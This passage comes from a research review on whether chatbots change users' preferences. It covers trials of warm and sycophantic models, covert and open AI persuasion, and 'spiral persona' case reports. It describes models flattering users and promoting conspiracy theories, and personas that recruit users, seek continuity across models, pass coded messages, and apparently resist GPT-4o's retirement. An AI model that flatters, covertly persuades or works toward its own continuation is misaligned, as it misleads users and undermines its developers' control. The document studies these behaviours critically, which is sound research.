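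In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the steered model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five settings of λ, from −1 to 1. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the model had summaries of their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

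The table compares people given warm models (λ above 0) with people given cold ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Users' answers | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 |
| How helpful the model was | 0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
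| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
| The model is more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | 11.0 |
| AI assistants really are conscious | 4.9 |

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the urge to have more of it. The two usually go together, but a heavy smoker can crave cigarettes while hardly enjoying them.

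The warm models' lead in engagement over the cold ones shrank by almost two thirds over the month, partly because people tired of the warm models and partly because they grew fonder of the cold ones. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week on average. It rose slightly faster with warmer models, although that difference was barely significant. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, so it may reflect the coming loss more than steadily growing attachment.

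Of these results, the wish for future companionship comes closest to a changed preference. Some of the 5.8-point gap could exist because cold models put people off. But people who had talked to a model for four weeks also wanted AI companionship more than people who had talked to one once, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. A month after a single session, the model's warmth made no detectable difference to this wish.

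Kirk and colleagues also let people choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. In the four-week trial 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. Goodbyes didn't simply increase with the model's warmth, since many people with the coldest model also said goodbye. Of these, 16% felt worse for it.

For 23% of people, wanting rose over the month while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. That figure isn't alarming by itself, because wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so about 28% would have shown this pattern if the two had been unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. One more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warm model instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who had both a warm model and emotional conversations.

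Growing attachment needn't be bad. Old friends may miss each other more even as they find each other less exciting, but they usually benefit from the friendship. The trial found no clear benefit from warmth. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm model, but this effect weakened over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing, and the results are consistent with only small effects. Larger ones may take more than a month to appear. The trial also recruited a cross-section of adults, so it can't rule out benefits or harms to very lonely people.

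People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had a single session, the policy group seemed to have improved while the emotional group stayed the same. That would mean the emotional conversations mostly failed to help, rather than directly causing harm, but this comparison wasn't randomised either.

### How much warmth, and what it changes

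Engagement, attachment and the wish for companionship all peaked when the model's warmth was set to a λ of about 0.5. They were lower at 1, perhaps because the model's displays of feeling seemed false. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale. Warmth rose over those years, and the typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.3, already fairly close to the setting with the strongest effects.

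People clearly noticed when the model could remember earlier conversations, but its memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked it, how sad they were to stop or how much companionship they wanted. Memory did make the model seem a little more like a friend, and AI assistants in general seem a little more conscious. People felt that warm models remembered them better even when the models had no memory, which may be why real memory added so little.

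The change in views about consciousness is a change in belief, so it fails the first of the three tests. It could still support a change in wants, because someone who thinks an assistant has feelings has a new reason to keep it company. Most people in the trial still thought AI isn't conscious. After a single session, warmth had no detectable effect on whether people thought AI was really conscious, so a month of conversations seems to have changed their view of AI in general.

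These results suggest that the risk of training on user response depends on which response a company uses. A company that trained on ratings from first conversations would see warm models lead by almost three times as much as they did after a month. Training on later ratings would correct this. Training on return visits might favour warmth more over time, if people act on their wish for companionship. The trial can't show whether they would, because the researchers paid people to come back.

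### Flattery after a quarrel

Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as λ went from −1.5 to 1.5, so some of the effects in the trial may have occurred because the model agreed with users, not because it was friendly.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested flattery on 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being someone whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot.

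| | First imagined dispute | Second imagined dispute | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The figures compare average ratings after flattering replies with those after unflattering ones. People also trusted the flattering model more, thought its replies were better and were more willing to use it again. Neither a friendlier style nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed the effect on their judgement.

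An analysis in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggests one reason why participants were less willing to make peace. The flattering chatbot's replies mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to that person's point of view.

No group in these experiments went without advice, so part of the gap may come from the unflattering replies persuading people to apologise. The results are also closer to a change of belief than a change of wants. A man who has decided that his brother started the fight may still want peace as much as before but think his brother should ring first. If flattery made people less willing to listen in general, the effect would resemble the closed attitudes that spread so well in models of copying, but Cheng and colleagues asked each person about one dispute on one day, which can't show a general effect.

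Their finding that people wanted to return also comes from a single encounter, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial warm models appealed most in the first session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer trial. The researchers gave people a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or none, and those with an assistant talked to it every other day for three weeks. Flattery affected people's dealings with other humans, so an assistant could keep its users without becoming more enjoyable if their friends became less enjoyable by comparison.

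### What conversation logs can show

In all these trials, the researchers set the topics or gave people a list to choose from. Chat logs record what people discuss when nobody has set them a task. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025.

They looked for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, that the user would hand over moral judgements to the assistant, and that the user would hand over personal decisions. The most common severe risk was distorted belief, in about one conversation in 1,300. In about one in 2,100, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some users went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. At rates this low, small classification errors matter a lot. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary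 conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the severe cases would be mistakes.

Users' approval is a poor guide to whether an influence was welcome. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got a thumbs up more often than average. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got one less often than average, probably because many of these users said they regretted what they had done. A user may realise within minutes that it was a mistake to send a message the assistant wrote, but people who come to believe in a conspiracy usually don't realise they are wrong.

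The logs provide little evidence about whether users' values changed. The researchers found no case in the December sample where a user had clearly adopted a moral judgement that conflicted with their own values. But they could detect this only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed smoothly would have no reason to complain. The study also examined conversations separately and didn't follow users over time, so it couldn't compare what someone wanted at one point with what they wanted months later.

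Logs also lack a comparison group. A user who talks for hours about being under surveillance may have held that belief for years, and might otherwise have found encouragement in a web forum. Between late 2024 and late 2025, risky conversations became more common among those that users rated, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, different people had begun leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide.

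### Changing people's opinions

The evidence that chatbots can change opinions is much stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of these, an AI model or a human tried to persuade the participant. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses.

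The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The models also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

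Much of the advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced nearly 300 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Supplying many facts is a good way to change what people believe a policy would do, but it needn't change what they want. For example, someone who learns that a tax would pay for hospitals may have wanted hospitals all along.

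In ordinary use, an assistant can argue about a subject only if the conversation reaches it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Others kept an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the trial.

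The single open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by about 1 point, and the true effect could easily be zero.

Four in ten people with the covert assistant never encountered an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards economics. But this explains only part of the weak result. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to bring up basic income had more than twice as many conversations containing an argument as those who gave it the fewest, yet they changed their minds no more. A few sentences in the middle of a chat about household budgets are probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation about basic income.

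The comparison favours open persuasion somewhat, because the researchers measured its effect right after the conversation. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, about 60% of the initial effect remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as that of the covert campaign.

A week before that trial came out, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that the persuasive power in these studies hasn't carried over to the real world, because if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a tool this strong, its effects should be visible by now. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real influence will be harder to achieve than studies suggest. Tadepalli's argument is a good one against 20-point shifts across a country,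 but polls would easily miss a one-point shift, which could decide a close election.

A company that was open about its aims wouldn't need to reach many people. If the 21-point effect held for everyone, open conversations with one user in 21 would move average opinion as far as covert argument with every user. But it would be hard to get people to have those conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

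### Did anyone pass the idea on?

None of these trials counted people who picked up an idea from a participant. Kirk and colleagues didn't ask whether participants had recommended AI companionship to a friend, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured participants' own donations to charity but not whether they asked others to give.

Velez and colleagues asked whether people would recommend the assistant. Those given the covert version were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, and more likely to think it biased. The question was about the assistant, not basic income. A company that used its product to push an idea might lose users faster than the idea gained supporters.

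*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. In one of its experiments, 1,272 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, wrote a social media post about it and rated how likely they would be to share the post. They then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and did the writing task again.

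Three of the four models argued for the theories in most cases and made people believe the theories more. With Claude Opus 4.6, belief rose by 23 points out of 100, but the share of people who would probably post in favour of the theory rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could have been chance. The result for Grok 4 was similar, and Gemini 3 Pro produced no detectable change in people's willingness to post. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions.

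Arguing against a theory had a much larger effect on sharing. The share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about spreading claims that might be false, since being wrong in public can damage their reputation.

In terms of Heylighen's formula, the chatbots raised the share of people who adopted the idea but did little to raise how often they expressed it. That is a real obstacle for a false idea that depends on people to spread it, though it would matter less if the chatbots themselves kept convincing new people. The experiment also measured intentions a few minutes after the conversation and involved no real posts. Someone who would never post about a theory might still mention it to family in conversation.

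### A loyal customer is not yet a recruiter

Kirk and colleagues' results pass the first two tests reasonably well. People given warm models wanted AI companionship more than people given cold ones, and random assignment shows that the models caused the difference. The third test is whether the change helped an idea spread or last, which depends partly on where new users come from.

Suppose 1,000 people use an AI companion and 5% of them give it up each month. Then the company makes the companion warmer, and only 2.5% give it up each month. The table shows how many users there would be after ten years if advertising brings in 50 people a month, and how many if existing users instead persuade friends to join, adding 4% to their number each month.

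| | 5% leave each month | 2.5% leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising brings in 50 people a month | 1,000 | about 1,950 |
| Users bring in 4% of their number each month | about 300 | about 6,000 |

If advertising brings in new users, the stronger wish to stay eventually doubles the number of users and growth then stops, leaving the company with more loyal customers. If existing users recruit new ones, the same change turns a shrinking practice into one that grows until there is no one left to persuade. In that case, AI companionship would count as a preference-changing idea.

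It isn't known which row is closer to the truth. People tell friends about products they like, and some users of GPT-4o campaigned to keep it. But attachment could also make people less likely to recruit others. Someone who grows tired of talking to other people has fewer chances to recommend anything, and someone embarrassed about having an AI companion may never mention it.

Researchers could find out with a small addition to the four-week trial. They could give each participant ten invitations for friends to use the same chatbot, without asking anyone to send them, and give friends who join invitations of their own. If more friends joined, stayed and invited others when participants had warm models, the wish for companionship would be helping the practice spread. Before joining, friends would also need to report how much they want AI companionship, because people who already want it may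 be more likely to accept.

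## Case reports: spiral personas and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

In 2025 some chatbot users began posting long public statements on behalf of chatbots that claimed to be conscious, and encouraging other people to "awaken" chatbots of their own. Adele Lopez described these users in detail in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. She used the term "spiral persona" for a chatbot character that claims to be awake, urges its user to spread its message, and very often writes about spirals.

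### What Lopez found

Lopez had set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had developed psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. She read hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, and did so by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. Few of the people she found seemed psychotic, but their accounts had changed in much the same way.

Typically, someone with an ordinary Reddit account, sometimes a long-unused one, announced in April 2025 that ChatGPT had woken up. In May they introduced the chatbot's persona to several Reddit forums at once, with a short preface of their own and a long manifesto from the chatbot. They called themselves and the persona a "dyad", and the relationship often became romantic. They posted less and less about their earlier interests. By June many had started a project for the persona, and by July some were posting almost nothing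 they had written themselves. One user joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots."

Lopez says the timing and order varied a lot, so this is a composite of many accounts. In *Parasitic AI* (2026), written for the nonprofit CivAI, she reported that about 30% of cases led to a project. Some users founded forums or websites. Others campaigned for AI rights, saved descriptions of their persona so that it could continue on another company's model, or circulated short texts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Many of the manifestos were openly intended to end up in the training data of future models.

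The personas treated the Spiral as a symbol of consciousness, growth and unity among AI systems. They called their self-awareness "the Flame", and used "the Ache" for the supposed pain of losing all memory when a chat ends. Many decorated their messages with alchemical symbols, and a few talked to each other in code through users who copied the messages back and forth.

Journalists independently found similar stories. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes Micky Small, a screenwriter who used ChatGPT to work on scripts. In spring 2025, while she was using it for ordinary writing, it told her that it had been with her through many lifetimes. She thought this was crazy, but it kept going and told her she was 42,000 years old. She spent two months absorbed in these conversations.

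One reader who replied to Lopez had set out to study how chatbots develop personas, and was caught up in it himself from April to late June. He described boundless energy, little appetite, and a feeling that the chatbot had become half of his brain. Other readers told him this sounded like mania. He now reminds himself that the chatbot would agree with him if he said the moon was made of cheese.

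### Why it began in the spring of 2025

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next three months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o came out in late April, too late to have started the rise. ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats on 10 April, which was also slightly too late. Lopez therefore suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March, though a surge of new users at about the same time could have had a similar effect.

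The themes existed before the wave. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) reported in February that a religion generated by AI already had devotees and its own cryptocurrency. John David Pressman, another reader who replied to Lopez, had since 2023 been collecting passages in which language models wrote about themselves in terms of recursion, dreams and the void. Lopez accepts that these elements existed earlier but thinks the sequence from awakening to recruitment was new.

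A model also did not need to have read about the Spiral to produce it. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which draws on a report in The Verge, Lopez got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024. Users' complaints support this. Some were upset to find strangers posting "their" discoveries and assumed somebody had stolen them. They would have had less reason to be surprised if they had copied the ideas from one another.

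### From 115 cases to 10,000

When a reader asked how many people were affected, Lopez guessed "thousands to ten-thousands", and she later put the low end at about 2,000. She had recorded 115 cases on Reddit, had many more that she hadn't yet written down, and had looked through about half of one list of relevant forums. She based her guess on this and on the similar groups that existed on Discord, Facebook, X and LinkedIn.

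By August 2026, an estimate of 10,000 cases at one point in 2025 was circulating. TechRepublic described it as uncertain, but on the same day Loupia (2026) incorrectly reported in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* that Lopez had counted about 10,000 cases. If the estimate is right, there were about 87 cases for every one Lopez recorded.

It's also unclear what counts as a case. Lopez looked for a recognisable pattern of posting, so her estimate covers only people who posted, including some who seemed to be doing fine. Another reader pointed out that most people write little or nothing online. 10,000 visible cases would mean a million affected people if only one in 100 posted about it, but not many more than 10,000 if the personas persuaded nearly everyone to post. Estimating the total therefore requires knowing how often the personas got their users to post,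 which nobody has measured.

Most of the publicity reached few people. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which also draws on The Verge, says many of the accounts got little or no engagement. They could still have recruited people. If someone posts 200 times and each post reaches ten new people, the idea can maintain its number of holders if one reader in 2,000 adopts it and keeps it. But Lopez's 2026 article says the behaviour usually appeared spontaneously, without one of the circulated texts, which allows a rough estimate of how much recruiting went on.

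Suppose the model alone starts 1,000 cases, and each case leads on average to 0.1 others. The total is then about 1,110, and about one in ten cases came from another user. If each case led to 0.5 others instead, half of all cases would have come from other users. So if most cases were spontaneous, each led on average to fewer than 0.5 others, and the idea would have died out unless the model kept starting new cases. This estimate of spread between users could be too low, because someone who read about an awakened chatbot and then asked their own whether it was conscious would look like a spontaneous case.

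### A sincere persona in a harmful pattern

Lopez compared the harmful cases to parasitism, and in *Persona Parasitology* Raymond Douglas asked what that comparison would predict. Douglas argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models and, like a virus, cannot act without a host. The persona, which seems to reappear in one chat after another, is in Douglas's view more like a symptom.

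This separates the character of a persona from the effects of the pattern it belongs to. Suppose one persona writes movingly about its fear of deletion and another doesn't mind being deleted. Users save and repost the first but not the second, so after many rounds most surviving personas write about fear. This can happen without any of them lying. A persona could be gentle, honest and even truly distressed, while the pattern that produces it makes people lose sleep and friends. For Douglas, a persona's good intentions aren't enough to show that the pattern is safe, but this doesn't entitle anyone to ignore what personas say about their own treatment.

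The argument is sound if copying explains much of the personas' spread. One of Lopez's readers suggested a comparison with prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already take that shape. Douglas mentions the same comparison and thinks it may be the better one. If GPT-4o would have arrived at spirals anyway, a text that triggers them passes on few details for selection to act on.

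Lopez's readers also disagreed about whether the users' wants had changed. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the users' beliefs explained their behaviour. Someone convinced that a conscious being is trapped and frightened will naturally post on its behalf, just as Christians spread the Bible because they think it is true. On this view, the users had wanted to help others all along and were mistaken about who needed help. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of it, and that many users also enjoyed the importance the persona gave them. Other readers thought these users had probably felt important before.

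Reports of people who stopped believing give nostalgebraist's view some support. In one account Lopez quotes, a user spent six months thinking ChatGPT might be conscious, until a newer Claude model challenged the story. ChatGPT then told the user it had been trying to please, though Lopez notes that this confession may have been another attempt to do so. The user lost interest along with the belief. From August 2025, Lopez also saw people return to posting about their old hobbies. If the personas changed what these people wanted, the change seems to have depended mostly on a belief, and it ended when the belief did.

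### Douglas's four predictions

Douglas made four predictions. The first, to be checked in late 2026, was that the phenomenon would split into specialised strains. Some would suit long private relationships and others rapid posting, with different versions for Reddit, Discord and people not drawn to mysticism. It would count against the parasite comparison if the personas still looked alike by then, or if single personas were still spreading by many routes at once.

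The best evidence of specialisation is in *Spiralware* (2026), the psychiatrist Tom Pollak's survey of AI products for spiritual transformation. The products include apps that speak as the user's higher self, imitations of living and dead gurus, oracles that read tarot or coffee grounds, and companions for people taking psychedelics. But entrepreneurs designed these for different customers, as companies do with other consumer products. The best-known product, a chatbot called The Architect, also reaches people by many routes. Robert Edward Grant announced it to his roughly 700,000 Instagram followers in early 2025. It began as a free version of ChatGPT, then moved to Grant's own platform and later to a paid streaming service, and people have consulted it by phone at Stonehenge.

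Outside the shops, descriptions from August 2026 still mention the themes Lopez listed a year earlier, so the prediction looks mostly wrong so far. But Douglas said that differences might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small, as it seems to have done.

Douglas also expected the personas' symbols to change while their useful behaviour stayed the same. They would go on seeking continuity, campaigning for rights and forming pairs with users, but something else would replace the spirals and alchemical signs. In February, NPR (2026) reported that AI agents on Moltbook, a site made for them, had founded a religion with a different name and look, Crustafarianism. Among human users the spiral has lasted, but this is hard to interpret because people find cases by looking for spirals. Lopez calls the alchemical triangles a good sign that such a persona is present. Douglas suggests that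 a persona could drop all these symbols and talk about productivity instead, in which case it might never be counted.

Douglas predicted that if AI companies tried to suppress the personas, versions able to evade the measures would appear within months. The coded messages Lopez saw in 2025 can't have been a response to suppression, because they came before any serious attempt at it. Users deliberately moved personas from GPT-4o to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, often at the persona's suggestion, whereas Douglas's prediction was about selection among many variants. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 was probably the strongest measure so far, even if the company had other reasons for it. TechRepublic reported that posts about the Spiral then fell sharply. Newer models can still produce the behaviour under some conditions, but six months after the withdrawal there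 was little sign that versions able to evade suppression had appeared.

Finally, Douglas expected most cases to be either mildly or severely harmful, with fewer in between, because a pattern that depends on its users staying well enough to spread it would become gentler, while one that doesn't could become more harmful. Douglas was least sure of this prediction, and nobody has the data to check it. Lopez thought that most of the personas she saw harmed their users, mainly by encouraging false beliefs. Pollak, whose work includes reading conversations that ended very badly, thinks that many spiritual experiences with chatbots may be harmless or valuable. Lopez and Pollak were looking at different people. Newspapers also prefer to report disasters, and contented users seldom write to researchers, so moderate cases would look rare even if most cases were moderate.

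### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI first retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Many people with spiral personas grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and many other users also objected. OpenAI brought the model back within days. An employee who posts as "roon" described getting private messages asking for its return, and found it unnerving that "many of the messages are clearly written by 4o".

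Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had been lucky to win such devoted supporters, but later doubted that it was luck. The messages are weak evidence that GPT-4o planned the campaign. Someone who has ChatGPT write their emails will probably have it write their complaint too, and any capable model would write it. Showing that GPT-4o organised its own defence would require conversations in which it was the first to suggest one, and a comparison with how often other models do so when users mention a coming retirement.

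The protest very probably helped persuade OpenAI to reverse its decision. Companies rarely reverse a decision like this within days unless customers complain, and the model stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months. It is less clear how much of the protest came from attachment. Some users preferred GPT-4o's writing style, and people also complain when companies discontinue ordinary products such as a lipstick. The complaints are also weak evidence about typical users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by early 2026, and if one in 10,000 wrote in, OpenAI would receive 80,000 messages.

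Some evidence suggests that attachment played some part. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people given warm models were sadder to lose them than people given cold ones, although they found them no more helpful. The grief that Lopez describes also goes beyond annoyance at a changed product. To learn more, OpenAI could check whether the people who complained had used the model mostly for personal conversations or for work.

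Attachment helped a group of existing users keep the model for half a year, but then the company withdrew it. Unlike an idea, which a few stubborn supporters can keep alive for decades, a chatbot model on a company's servers depends on the company. Users could recreate a persona elsewhere from saved descriptions, and some were evidently satisfied with the result, but the fall in posts after February 2026 suggests that many weren't, or had lost interest.

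Those who stayed may be quite loyal. In March 2026 Lopez reported that about half of the accounts she was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral since the previous August. At that rate, about 30% would have remained by August 2026, but TechRepublic reported that month that about half of her original accounts were still active and devoted to the subject. Either the less committed people left early, or TechRepublic was repeating Lopez's March figure.

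### Other explanations

Prior interest in mysticism partly explains who was affected. Lopez thought the strongest predictors were psychedelic use or heavy cannabis use, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in spirituality. To her surprise, sexual or romantic role-play with chatbots didn't seem to matter. These are impressions from reading posts, and they need to be checked against a comparison group. If 40% of the affected accounts mentioned mysticism, that would mean little if 40% of other people in the same forums did too. Perhaps 30% of the accounts were new, so they had no earlier posts showing their owners' interests. Prior interest in mysticism also can't explain the timing, because people didn't suddenly become more mystical in the first week of April.

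GPT-4o's training explains the timing better. Lopez traced the vast majority of cases to GPT-4o, but she also cites an estimate that it answered 65% of ChatGPT queries. It should therefore have started about 65% of ChatGPT cases even if it was no more likely per query to start one than OpenAI's other models. The table shows how much more likely it would have been than those models, per query, to start a case.

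| Share of ChatGPT cases that began with GPT-4o | Risk per query, compared with other ChatGPT models |
|---|---|
| 65% | the same |
| 80% | about 2 times |
| 90% | about 5 times |
| 95% | about 10 times |

"Vast majority" could mean any of the last three rows. The kind of conversation also matters. TechRepublic cites Anthropic research in which several models drifted from their usual assistant manner when users confided in them or asked about the model's nature, and drifted much less during coding. A model used for long personal chats would therefore produce more of these personas than an identically trained model used for spreadsheets.

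Sincere concern for AI welfare probably explains much of the posting. This is the explanation nostalgebraist favours, and Lopez is most comfortable with the users who campaign openly for AI rights. Some of them may have cared about AI rights before their chatbot raised the subject. Ordinary product loyalty could explain why many people joined the GPT-4o campaign, but it hardly explains why anyone would write manifestos for future models to read.

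GPT-4o tended to produce such characters in long personal conversations, people with certain interests were readier to believe them, and those who believed them tried to help. Together, these explanations cover most of what Lopez saw without supposing that an idea spread by changing what people wanted. They don't cover the users who kept going after forums had removed their posts and hardly anybody was reading them. Some of those users may have come to value the mission for its own sake, but some people also keep writing unread blogs for years without a chatbot being involved.

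### The missing denominator

Case reports are good at showing that something happens. For example, few people would have predicted before 2025 that a chatbot's users would hold conversations in code on its behalf. To show how often something happens, a researcher needs to know how many people could have been affected. Showing what caused it requires knowing how often it happens to similar people without the supposed cause.

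Ten thousand cases among 800 million weekly users would be one in 80,000. Some people take up a consuming spiritual interest every year for reasons unrelated to software. If one ChatGPT user in 10,000 would have done so anyway, that would be 80,000 people a year, and they could include every one of Lopez's cases. The chatbot would then have influenced the content of the obsessions in those cases without causing them. The one-in-10,000 rate is hypothetical, and the real rate might be much lower.

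OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 people. NPR (2026) reported the figure in January but couldn't verify it. A rate is more informative than a collection of case reports, but this one doesn't show by itself whether ChatGPT causes these signs. Manic people use ChatGPT for the same reasons as everyone else, and some would show the same signs in their emails.

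OpenAI may already have the data for a proper comparison. Software companies often release an update to some users before others. If OpenAI released its March 2025 update this way, and chose the first group at random, it could check whether those users began talking about awakened chatbots sooner. It could also check whether the difference disappeared once everyone had the update, and whether the people affected still cared about AI consciousness a year later, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o.

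## Ideas that spread through AI systems themselves

In the trials and case reports so far, an AI system talked to a person, who then decided whether to pass anything on. But AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now also pass ideas to one another through messages, files and shared records of their work. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit argues that this could remove an old limit on how harmful ideas can become. When only people could copy ideas, an idea that killed everyone who held it died with them. An idea that AI systems mostly copy from each other could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

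### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Kulveit uses the Xhosa prophecy as an example of the old limit. In 1856 a Xhosa girl, Nongqawuse, said she had met two men by a river who gave the names of people long dead. They told her that the whole nation would rise from the dead if the Xhosa killed their cattle and stopped planting. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that about 85% of adult men obeyed. The Xhosa killed some 400,000 cattle in 13 months. About 40,000 people starved, at least 40,000 more left home to look for food, and almost all the remaining Xhosa land went to white settlers and to black clients of the Cape government.

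Many believers in the cattle-killing prophecy must have outlived the belief, since most men took part and there are more than nine million Xhosa today. Kulveit's statement that the belief "died with the community that it destroyed" is therefore only partly right. The order to kill cattle disappeared mainly because everyone could see that the dead hadn't risen. Other parts of the prophecy lasted longer, including the promise of a redeemer connected with Sifuba-sibanzi, the Broad-Chested One. Bradford and Qotole, in *A great debate*, quote a historian who was still invoking that name in the mid-1880s, during another drought and another outbreak of cattle disease.

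A harmful idea can stop spreading because its holders die or because they find out that it was wrong. Copying between AI systems would weaken the first limit, but it needn't weaken the second if somebody checks whether the promised results happened.

Neither limit helped the Xhosa much, because the belief had spread to most of the population before anyone could see from the famine how much harm it did. After that, the deaths and disappointment could only prevent a repeat.

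The case is also a poor example of an idea that changed what people wanted. Like the people who denounced witches, the believers were mistaken about how to get what they already wanted. Lungsickness, a cattle disease, had reached the Cape on a ship in 1853, and one chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Peires found that many Xhosa were already slaughtering their herds before the disease could kill them. In 1855 at least five other prophets were active in the affected areas, where people heard similar orders to kill their cattle. The Xhosa king at first killed animals only from infected herds and kept his corn. Believers thought that witchcraft had defiled the living cattle and that healthy ones would replace them.

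Lungsickness later spread across Africa without causing anything similar elsewhere. When it reached the Xhosa, they had already suffered a series of military defeats and lost much of their land. Peires also blames missionaries and trade for disrupting the older social order. The prophecy spread to 85% of men in those conditions, but it might not have spread in a prosperous decade.

### Harm and spread in disease

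Kulveit's argument borrows from the study of disease, where biologists describe a trade-off between harm and spread. A germ that multiplies faster inside a patient often infects more people per day, but it also makes the patient sicker, so that the patient dies or takes to bed sooner. The number of people each patient infects is the daily rate multiplied by the number of days. Here are three imaginary strains:

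| Strain | People infected per day | Days of spreading | People infected per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Severe | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The moderately deadly strain spreads the most. The best-known real case is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. The first strain killed nearly every rabbit it infected. Within a few years somewhat milder strains had become more common, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others.

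The trade-off limits only the harm that interferes with spreading, so it was never a very strict limit on harmful ideas. Kulveit suggests that COVID spread well partly because it killed a fairly small share of patients. But people with COVID mostly infect others in the first days of illness, and those who die usually do so weeks later, so a deadlier version could have spread about as well. Some habits also do their harm late. Smoking kills many of the people who take it up, but usually decades after they have introduced their friends to it.

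The limit disappears when a germ lives mainly in another species. Bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but those deaths have almost no effect on its spread among birds. Kulveit argues that an idea that spreads mainly among AI systems could likewise harm people with little effect on its own spread.

How far the limit weakens depends on who does the copying. Suppose a change to an idea harms people so badly that they make half as many copies of it, while AI systems make more copies than before. The change still increases the total number of copies if AI systems add more than people stop making.

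| Share of copies that people make | Gain among AI systems needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 95% | 950% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 2.6% |

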